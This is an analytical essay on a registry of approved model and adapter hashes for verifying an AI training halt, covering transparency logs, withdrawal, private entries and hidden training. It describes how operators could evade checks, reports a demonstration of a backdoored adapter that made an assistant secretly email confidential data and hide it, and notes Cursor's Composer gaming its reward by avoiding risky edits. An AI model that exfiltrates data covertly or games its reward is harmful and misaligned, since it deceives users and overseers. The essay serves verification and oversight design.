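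Log entries are permanent, so an entry alone cannot mean that a model is allowed. The registry should log each approval and each withdrawal as a separate event and calculate the allowlist from those events. Anyone with a copy of the log could then repeat the calculation and check the signed list.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has run a large commercial system with a transparency log, Private Cloud Compute (PCC), since 2024. PCC handles requests from Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, when the requests are too demanding for a phone or computer. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company publishes in an append-only log the measurements of all code that runs on the servers. Before a device sends a request, it checks the server's attestation and encrypts the request so that only servers whose measurements match a logged release can read it.

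During a training halt, most customers would have no reason to refuse an unlisted model, so the loader and the verifier would have to refuse it instead.

Apple's procedure resembles immediate registration with a later audit. Apple approves and logs its own releases, then publishes the software for inspection within 90 days, or sooner if the relevant updates are already out. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists tools that let outsiders check the log's consistency, download the programs and run a release on a Mac. Apple offers up to $100,000 to anyone who finds a way to run unattested code on the servers.

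Outside researchers have found that publication leaves some gaps. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) tested how the servers handle the tokens that authorise requests. Apple's public source code includes a check of one token's signature, but the servers accepted the token after the researchers overwrote its signature with zeros. Requests still needed a second, valid token, so this didn't open the service to everyone. The researchers also point out that outsiders can't rebuild the programs from source, so a reviewer can confirm which program is running but not that it came from the code they read.

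Less is clear about models and adapters. Dittmar and colleagues found that each request specifies a model, an adapter and a tokenizer. Apple gives model assets the same integrity protection as code, which should prevent anyone from altering the weights on a server unnoticed. But in its promise to publish every production image, Apple mentions the operating system, applications and executables, not the weights. The public research tools run demonstration models.

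Apple's security guide has a section on "cloud-distributed assets" that help manage a running server's behaviour, according to a copy of the contents list recorded by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents. The list also mentions cryptexes, the disk images Apple uses to distribute PCC applications. The Eclectic Light Company's *Cryptexes, AI and Creedence Clearwater Revival* (2025) describes how Macs receive many components of Apple Intelligence as cryptexes. Server adapters may arrive this way too, but it is unconfirmed whether each one has its own log entry.

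A public log matters when outsiders want to know whether a model has changed. Dittmar and colleagues repeated selected questions between December 2025 and early March 2026, got the same answers, and concluded that the model hadn't changed. A public entry for each set of weights would have been more direct evidence. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) adds that the log makes it harder to replace a release silently but doesn't prove how each logged program, configuration or model treats private data.

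In June 2026, Apple announced that it was extending PCC to NVIDIA GPUs in Google's cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a design that combines NVIDIA's confidential mode with Intel TDX and Google's Titan security chip. Google Cloud identifies the GPUs as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Two features would be useful for a halt:

- Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. A verifier could use a similar ledger to list every declared GPU.
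- For components that could leak users' data, attestation relies on at least two independent vendors, so a single stolen key should not be enough to forge a report.

Apple alone still approves the software, even though Google owns the machines. This separates approval from hardware ownership, but Apple is approving its own work because it also provides the service. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* notes that the extension adds more vendors and supply chains that users must trust. The extra vendors would probably do little to reassure a rival state, since Apple, Google, Intel and NVIDIA are all American companies.

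### Withdrawal and expiry

An authority may need to withdraw an entry because an audit failed, a signing key leaked or a declaration was false. Proposals for signing models cover adding entries much more fully than removing them. With Sigstore, users can still verify a signature after the certificate behind it has expired. That makes sense for proof of origin, which doesn't change, but permission to run a model can end.

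To withdraw an adapter, the registry would log the withdrawal and issue a new list. Loaders would then refuse to load the adapter and delete any copies in memory. If each entry records its parent models, the registry can also find every merged or quantised descendant of the adapter.

Withdrawing a base model would disable every adapter that depends on it. On the example server, 5,000 customers could lose service at once. The authority should therefore have milder options, such as a ban on new adapters for that base or a deadline for customers to move to another base. It could reserve an immediate stop for cases where continued use would do serious harm.

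With expiry dates, most old entries would drop off the list without anyone deciding to remove them. The entry for the bank's adapter could expire after three nights, which leaves some room for a failed update. At a million new adapters a day, the list would hold 365 million hashes (11.7 gigabytes) if entries lasted a year, but only 2 million (64 megabytes) if they lasted two days.

Short terms for entries have the same trade-off with outages as a short validity period for the list. Base models change less often, so their terms could be much longer.

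### Keeping entries private

A hash doesn't reveal the weights, but the rest of an entry may show who trained an adapter, for which customer and how often. Even the hash alone can reveal which companies have registered a public adapter, because anyone with a copy can compute its hash and search the registry for it.

The registry can prevent this by publishing a commitment instead:

c = H(s ‖ record)

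The record is the full entry, and s is a long random number that the operator keeps secret. Without s, nobody can test a guess about the contents. When the server loads the adapter, the operator gives the loader both the record and s. The loader recomputes c, looks it up and then checks the adapter against the record as usual.

If the authority challenges an entry, the operator has to open it within a fixed time, perhaps in the sealed room that Cankaya proposes. The operator can't substitute a more innocuous record because that record would produce a different c. If the operator fails to open the entry, the authority withdraws the entry and investigates.

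*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies a related idea to a public agency that evaluates grant applications with AI. The agency signs a document listing the hashes of the approved model, software, scoring rules and prompt template, and publishes it in a transparency log. An independent verifier compares the running system with these hashes while the model stays secret. Because the log fixes the document's date, the agency can't quietly change its definition of the approved system.

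Private entries would still reveal when an operator registers adapters and how many. The bank could hide its schedule by letting its provider submit all customers' entries in one nightly batch. The base model's hash should stay public so the authority can find the affected adapters if it withdraws the base.

Secrecy also harms safety because it prevents independent researchers from examining an adapter and other companies from copying a fix. The authority could require providers to disclose the problem behind an urgent fix even if the adapter remains private.

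### When states disagree

The draft agreement requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve large training runs in writing. If every registry entry also needed both signatures, either state could block the other's commercial products by doing nothing. If one signature were enough, a state could approve its own models even if the agreement forbids them.

The authority could add small adapters to the allowlist automatically and give either state, say, 30 days to object. A disputed adapter would stay in use unless the objecting state showed evidence of a serious violation. A new base model would need both states' signatures before anyone could serve it, because a wrong approval would have much greater consequences.

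The two sides would also have to agree on what happens after an objection. Cankaya proposes steps of increasing disclosure for any suspected violation, which should end in a finding of technical error or deliberate cheating. For a disputed adapter, these steps could start with the declaration, move to the training record, and end with repeating the training in the sealed room. A limit on open objections would stop a state from disputing everything to slow its rival down.

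Some disputes would be about a model's ancestry. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) considers an auditor who can only query a model and inspect the images it produces. The auditor tries to expose a company that passes off a LoRA-adapted model as an unrelated one, or as the unmodified base. The paper assumes the company used the standard LoRA procedure and acknowledges that a more sophisticated company might use custom methods to avoid detection. A state would be that sophisticated, so direct access to the weights and training records would provide much stronger evidence.

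### Would a registry favour large firms?

Compliance has fixed costs, which are easier to bear for a company with many adapters. If a licence and its yearly audit cost a hypothetical $200,000, a provider with 5,000 adapters would pay $40 per adapter, while a start-up with ten would pay $20,000.

Small firms could avoid the cost by asking a licensed cloud provider to sign for them. But the provider might be a competitor, and it would learn what they were building and could delay their entries. The authority could reduce this problem by offering its own automatic service at a low fee per entry, with the same time limits for everyone. It could also license independent signers that don't sell AI services.

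There may be no one with an interest in paying for an open model's approval. If only the original developer could apply, a company that had abandoned a model or wanted to sell its successor could keep the old one off the list by not applying. Anyone should therefore be able to submit public weights, and one approval should cover every operator.

A training halt would already protect companies with strong existing models from new rivals. Adapters would be one of the few ways left for smaller firms to compete, so being able to add adapter hashes quickly and cheaply would matter more than in an ordinary market.

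## What can an approved hash not show?

An approved hash shows that a server holds a particular set of weights. The operator may still be training an adapter for those weights on the same chips. An approved model can also do harm, and its behaviour can change because of text and stored data that a hash of its weights does not cover.

### Training on top of an unchanged base

In July 2026, the teams behind SGLang and Miles, a system for reinforcement learning, trained Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* describes how the trainer and the serving engine took turns on the same 64 Nvidia GB300 GPUs:

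1. The engine wrote 64 answers to maths problems, each at most 4,096 tokens long.
2. The trainer used the scores to update an adapter of rank 32.
3. The engine replaced the old adapter in GPU memory with the new one, and the next step began.

After 12 hours and 60 steps of training, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 13 of 30 problems (43.3%) to 23 (76.7%). Some of the gain may come from shorter answers rather than better mathematics, because the test counted any solution longer than 4,096 tokens as wrong. Either way, the training changed the model's behaviour substantially.

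The engine kept the base weights in GPU memory throughout and never rewrote them, so a verifier could have hashed them at any time and found no change. But the adapter changed about every 12 minutes. The teams' software compared SHA-256 hashes of the tensors on both sides of each transfer and raised an error if an update had changed nothing. A registry that covered adapters would therefore have received 60 new hashes.

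The trainer passed each adapter to the engine through shared GPU memory, so no file had to come from a disk or cross a network tap at the edge of the cluster. A hash check would have covered these adapters only if the loader controlled that route. The verifier therefore has to approve the serving software as well as the weights, and make sure it contains no trainer and accepts no adapters through shared GPU memory.

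LMSYS also points out that a matching checksum proves only that an adapter arrived, not that the engine uses it. To check whether the engine was using the adapter, the teams had both the trainer and the engine score the same fixed text after every update. If the two scores changed together, the engine was applying the new adapter. A verifier could use the same test to confirm that a server uses the adapter recorded in its log.

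### How much computation did the run take?

The speed of the chips gives an upper limit. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists a peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each GPU in bfloat16, the format that the trainer used. For 64 GPUs over 12 hours (43,200 seconds), that gives

64 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 43,200 ≈ 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP

This is below the draft agreement's 10²² threshold for reporting and approval, so the run would have been lawful without either. The hardware would still have needed monitoring, because 64 GB300s have the bfloat16 capacity of about 160 H100s, ten times the limit for an undeclared cluster.

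The limit depends on which peak speed is used. NVIDIA gives a figure for a 72-GPU rack that works out at 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per GPU, apparently because it includes a speed-up for matrices with many zeros. Using that figure would double the limit to 1.4 × 10²². In 4-bit arithmetic, the same chips could perform up to 4.1 × 10²² operations in 12 hours, and Scher and colleagues count low-precision operations in full. A verifier could use this method to clear a run only if they knew which arithmetic the trainer used.

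The actual computation was far lower. The engine wrote 3,840 answers, or at most 15.7 million tokens. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, but according to NVIDIA it uses only 104 billion of them for each token. Writing each token and training the adapter on it takes about six operations per weight, so the total is

6 × (1.04 × 10¹¹) × (1.57 × 10⁷) ≈ 10¹⁹ FLOP

This figure leaves out the prompts, the tests and any repeated calculations, but it is only about a thousandth of the threshold. At that rate, the teams could have trained for about 500 days before they needed approval. A verifier who knew only the chips' peak speed could not tell how much computation the training had used. The upper limit based on that speed passes 10²² after 17 hours and 10²³, the level at which the draft bans further training of existing models, after about a week.

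### Training that rewrites the whole model

Training that changes the base model's weights also changes its hash, but a verifier could miss the change because weight updates can be very fast. Moonshot's tool, described in *checkpoint-engine 0.4.0* (2026), updates Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, across thousands of GPUs in about 20 seconds.

Other systems are in the same range. *Miles v0.1* (RadixArk, 2026) reports 53 seconds for Kimi K2 when the trainer broadcasts all the weights to every GPU, and 7 seconds when it sends each GPU only the part it needs. *WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) reduced the time GPUs stand idle during an update of a trillion-weight model by a further factor of 5.4. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), the trainer sends about 260 gigabytes after every step, which takes 15 to 18 seconds.

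At these speeds, an operator could load a model that is still being trained just after one inspection and restore the approved model before the next, so hourly hashes of GPU memory would be weak evidence on their own. The verifier would need to inspect at unpredictable times or have a log of every load between inspections. Systems that write weights directly into another machine's memory over the network could also bypass a loader on the receiving processor, so the approved software would have to block such writes.

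An operator can also train and serve at the same time. *Loquetier* (Zhang, Du et al., 2025) describes a system that answers customers' requests and fine-tunes adapters in one program, even in one batch. All requests share one pass through the base model, and the training requests then go through a backward pass that calculates changes to the adapter. The base weights stay fixed, and each training job can update only its own adapter.

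In a two-hour simulation using a model of 8 billion weights and based on traffic records from Microsoft's Azure cloud, 92% of requests met their response-time targets while training continued in the background. Training slowed down when customers were busy and sped up again afterwards. Inspectors who monitored power use might therefore see no separate training period, and they could not separate the machines used for training from those used for serving.

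Approving only serving software that has no backward pass would rule out this design, but not all training. An operator could try many small random changes to an adapter and keep the ones that scored best, which requires only ordinary inference. The draft's definition of training also covers such search methods. However, each trial would need a new adapter, so the loader would still detect a new hash.

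### Can the stream of new hashes reveal training?

The total number of new entries is a poor signal. If customers retrained all 5,000 adapters on the server in the earlier example every night, the registry would receive 5,000 new entries a day. The Kimi K3 run produced only 120 adapters a day.

Lineage is more informative. If each entry names the adapter it was trained from, the entries form chains, and the registry can count the links each chain gains per day. The table compares the two measures. The figures for Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, are upper limits based on its published update times.

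| Activity | New entries per day | Links added to the longest chain per day |
|---|---|---|
| Bank retrains one adapter nightly | 1 | 1 |
| 5,000 customers each retrain one adapter nightly | 5,000 | 1 |
| Cursor's Composer model | About 5 | About 5 |
| Cursor's Tab model | 12 to 16 | 12 to 16 |
| Kimi K3 run | 120 | 120 |
| Miles' run on GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion weights | About 330 | About 330 |

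A rule that flagged any chain with more than ten new links a day would catch both experimental runs and none of the 5,000 customers. But an operator could evade it by adding links more slowly. At ten updates a day, the Kimi K3 run would have taken six days instead of half a day, and the operator could have used the extra time to write more answers per step.

Slower updates hinder reinforcement learning, which works best when the newest version of the model writes the answers it learns from. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that data from older versions makes training harder and increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. The rule would probably make hidden training less efficient but would not stop it.

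The operator could also train on its own software and register only the final adapter, so that the registry would show a single new hash. Operators have a reason to use the serving cluster for training, because generating the model's answers takes up most of the time in reinforcement learning, according to RadixArk. But an operator with enough other chips could train without the serving cluster, and the loads on serving machines would not reveal the training. The verifier would then have to account for the work of every declared chip, not just those loads.

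### Can an operator hide the lineage?

A hash doesn't show which earlier weights a model or adapter was trained from, so the registry has to rely on declarations or signed training receipts. Without receipts, an operator could register all 60 versions from the Kimi K3 run as separate adapters for 60 invented customers.

An auditor with access to the weights could look for this. Small training steps leave successive versions nearly identical, whereas adapters trained separately on different data should differ much more. But the auditor should compare the product AB, not A and B themselves. For any invertible r × r matrix M,

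(AM)(M⁻¹B) = AB

An operator could therefore change almost every number in the adapter's files without changing what the adapter does, apart from rounding. The new files would have new hashes, and the new A and B might look unrelated to the originals, but their product would closely match the original product, which would reveal the relationship.

Ordinary training software already keeps much of the record that a registry would need. For example, the training software Miles has a method that sends only the bytes that changed since the last update. Each update includes an index that names the new version and the version it builds on. The receiving machine checks a hash of each resulting tensor and stops if one doesn't match. Hashing the result matters because applying the default kind of patch twice undoes it. A registry should likewise list the finished weights rather than the patch. Miles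 doesn't yet offer this method for adapters, but they are small enough to send whole.

### Which alarms would be false?

A commercial product can have the same pattern as a training run because the company may train the model while serving it. Cursor serves its Composer model to programmers, turns their reactions into scores, and trains the model on those scores. Jackson and colleagues say Cursor can release an improved version as often as every five hours. Cursor reports a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab, an earlier model that suggests code as the user types. The limit of ten links a day would flag Tab but not Composer, even though both learn from users in much the same way.

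An alarm about such a product would correctly indicate training, leaving open how much was taking place. Each Composer cycle collects billions of tokens, but Jackson and colleagues do not give the model's size. If the model used 30 billion weights per token and trained all of them on 2 billion tokens, one cycle would take 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The running total would pass 10²² FLOP after 28 cycles, or about six days. Unless the agreement required adding up compute across cycles, the company could argue that each five-hour cycle is a separate run and needs no approval.

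Other innocent patterns are easier to recognise:

- Regular retraining produces long chains that grow slowly. *Equal-information evaluation of credit assignment in modular financial reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out a routine in which a trading system updates an adapter every day on its own mistakes.
- Replacing a base model produces a sudden burst. *ReLoRA* (2026) describes a way to adapt existing adapters to a new base, which can be up to 8.9 times faster than other methods. The example server would submit 5,000 new entries almost at once, but each chain would gain only one link.
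- Personal assistants may produce many chains that each grow quickly. *LOCAL* (2026) describes agents that learn from each user's replies and from the results of their own actions. It runs on users' devices, but a cloud service could do the same for a million people.

Even a small share of such customers could trigger more false alarms than real ones. If 1% of the 5,000 customers updated their adapters hourly, the rule would flag 50 of them. With one hidden training run in the same cluster, 50 of the 51 alarms would be false. That would be tolerable if an alarm only triggered an automatic request for training receipts, but not if it shut down the service.

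### An approved adapter can still be harmful

A hash identifies an adapter but does not show what the adapter does. In September 2026, Red Hat reproduced a demonstration by researchers at Origin in which a 35-megabyte adapter, trained on 270 examples, made an assistant meant for a drug-research laboratory leak confidential findings. When a request contained such findings, the assistant emailed them to an outside address, then gave a normal answer that did not mention the email. It handled ordinary requests properly and still sent legitimate emails to colleagues.

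The demonstration used invented data, and its email tool only wrote to a local file. The base model had half a billion weights, and the published test used four prompts, two of which triggered the harmful behaviour. The demonstration therefore shows that such an adapter is possible, but not how reliably the method would work on a large commercial model.

No limit on training computation would stop an adapter like this, because training on 270 examples takes almost none. If the authority had approved the adapter, the loader would have accepted it every time, and the hash check would have guaranteed that customers received exactly the harmful version.

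Red Hat argues that nobody can find this kind of behaviour by scanning the file. There is no known-good copy to compare it with, and the adapter is supposed to change how the model behaves. Tests are more promising but can miss harmful behaviour that only certain requests trigger. A test with confidential-looking documents would probably have caught this adapter, because its trigger was a broad subject. An adapter that responded only to one company's name would be much harder to catch.

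Undesirable behaviour can also arise by accident. Cursor's Composer model learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. Cursor tests each version before release, but it discovered this problem by monitoring the model in use. Every version could have had a valid registry entry despite this problem.

Red Hat mainly recommends monitoring the model's actions, such as sending data to an unfamiliar address, and blocking unexpected network connections. It sells software for this, but the advice makes sense because monitoring can detect an action even when its cause is hidden in the weights. Red Hat also recommends adversarial tests before release, a signed record of who trained the adapter and on what data, and loading each adapter by its hash instead of a name such as "latest".

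A registry would help after someone discovered the harm. Red Hat loaded the adapter into a running server, used it and removed it. The only record was an ordinary web-server response. A load log would have preserved the adapter's hash. If the log recorded every load, the authority could then withdraw the adapter everywhere and tell the affected customers.

The authority can approve a hash under a training halt without testing the model for harm, but customers might still read "approved" as "safe". Each entry should therefore state what the authority checked, for example "lawful training history; behaviour not tested".

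### Behaviour that comes from outside the weights

The same weights can behave very differently depending on what else the server gives them. The table shows which of these influences a registry could cover.

| Influence on the model | Could the registry list it? | Other check |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's standing instructions | Yes, as a hash of the text | Replay of sample requests |
| Customers' prompts | No, because they are new each time | Monitoring for misuse |
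| Stored context in the KV cache | No | Approved software that records which adapter produced it |
| Learned prefixes | Yes, in the same way as adapters | Caches only from attested servers |
| Adapters generated on demand | Only the generator | Log of the hash of every generated adapter |

A registry can reasonably leave out prompts if its purpose is to enforce a training halt. Scher and colleagues' draft excludes prompting from the methods it counts as creating frontier models, because prompting doesn't change a model's parameters. A registry with a wider purpose could include standing instructions, but it would need a new entry whenever the operator edited them.

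Stored context is harder to handle because it can outlast the adapter that produced it. A server that switches adapters during a conversation can keep the KV cache, which holds results computed with the old adapter. *Aura* (2026) describes a system that deliberately keeps the cache. It estimates the user's emotional state and can switch adapters between sentences in less than 10 milliseconds. One answer may therefore depend on several adapters, and a verifier would need to know where each switch occurred to replay it.

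This also complicates withdrawals. After the authority withdraws an adapter, the loader may delete it from memory, but caches computed with it can still affect open conversations. The simplest remedy is to delete those caches too and have the model reread each conversation with an approved adapter, but this takes time when conversations are long.

*LiveLoRA* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers a faster remedy for adapters with a restricted design. It keeps most of the model fixed so that the server can convert the cache from one adapter version to the next without rereading the conversation. In exact arithmetic, the result matches a full reread. With 32 conversations of 8,000 tokens each, the update was about 69 times faster on average. The method works only if the developers plan for it during training, so it would not help with most existing adapters.

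Version records would help with the rest. When Miles tests a model, it checks that every server has the same version of the weights and that no answer came from a mixture of versions. Approved serving software could label each part of the cache with the adapter's hash and refuse to reuse that part with a different adapter unless the registry allowed the combination.

Learned prefixes are easier to cover because they are fixed sets of trained numbers, much like adapters. Besides prefix tuning, Zhang and colleagues mention prompt tuning, which usually trains only the vectors that enter the first layer. For the example model with 70 billion weights, a prefix of keys and values that takes the place of 20 tokens has

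20 × 80 × 2 × 1,024 ≈ 3.3 million numbers

This takes up 6.6 megabytes at two bytes per number, a twentieth the size of the example adapter. The prompt-tuning version has only 20 × 8,192 numbers, or 0.33 megabytes, and would take about 44 minutes to send through a hidden channel at one kilobit per second. A registry can list both, but its rules should name them, because otherwise an operator could describe them as a kind of prompt.

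Generated adapters are harder to list because they do not exist until a customer needs them. *DiffLoRA*, which Zhang and colleagues cite as related work, uses a generative model to produce personalised adapter weights. If a service made a new adapter for every request, the registry could not approve each one beforehand. It could instead approve the generator and let the loader accept adapters that came directly from that generator inside an attested machine. The authority would then be approving everything the generator could produce, including adapters that nobody had tested. It might limit the adapters' rank and scaling, or ban generated adapters during a halt.

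The rules also have to define an adapter by its effect on the calculation, because software doesn't have to handle it as a weight file. *Orion* (2026) describes a way to run and train language models on Apple's Neural Engine. Its compiled program contains the base weights but receives the adapter's matrices, A and B, as ordinary input data, so it can switch adapters without recompiling. A loader that checked only weight files would miss these adapters.
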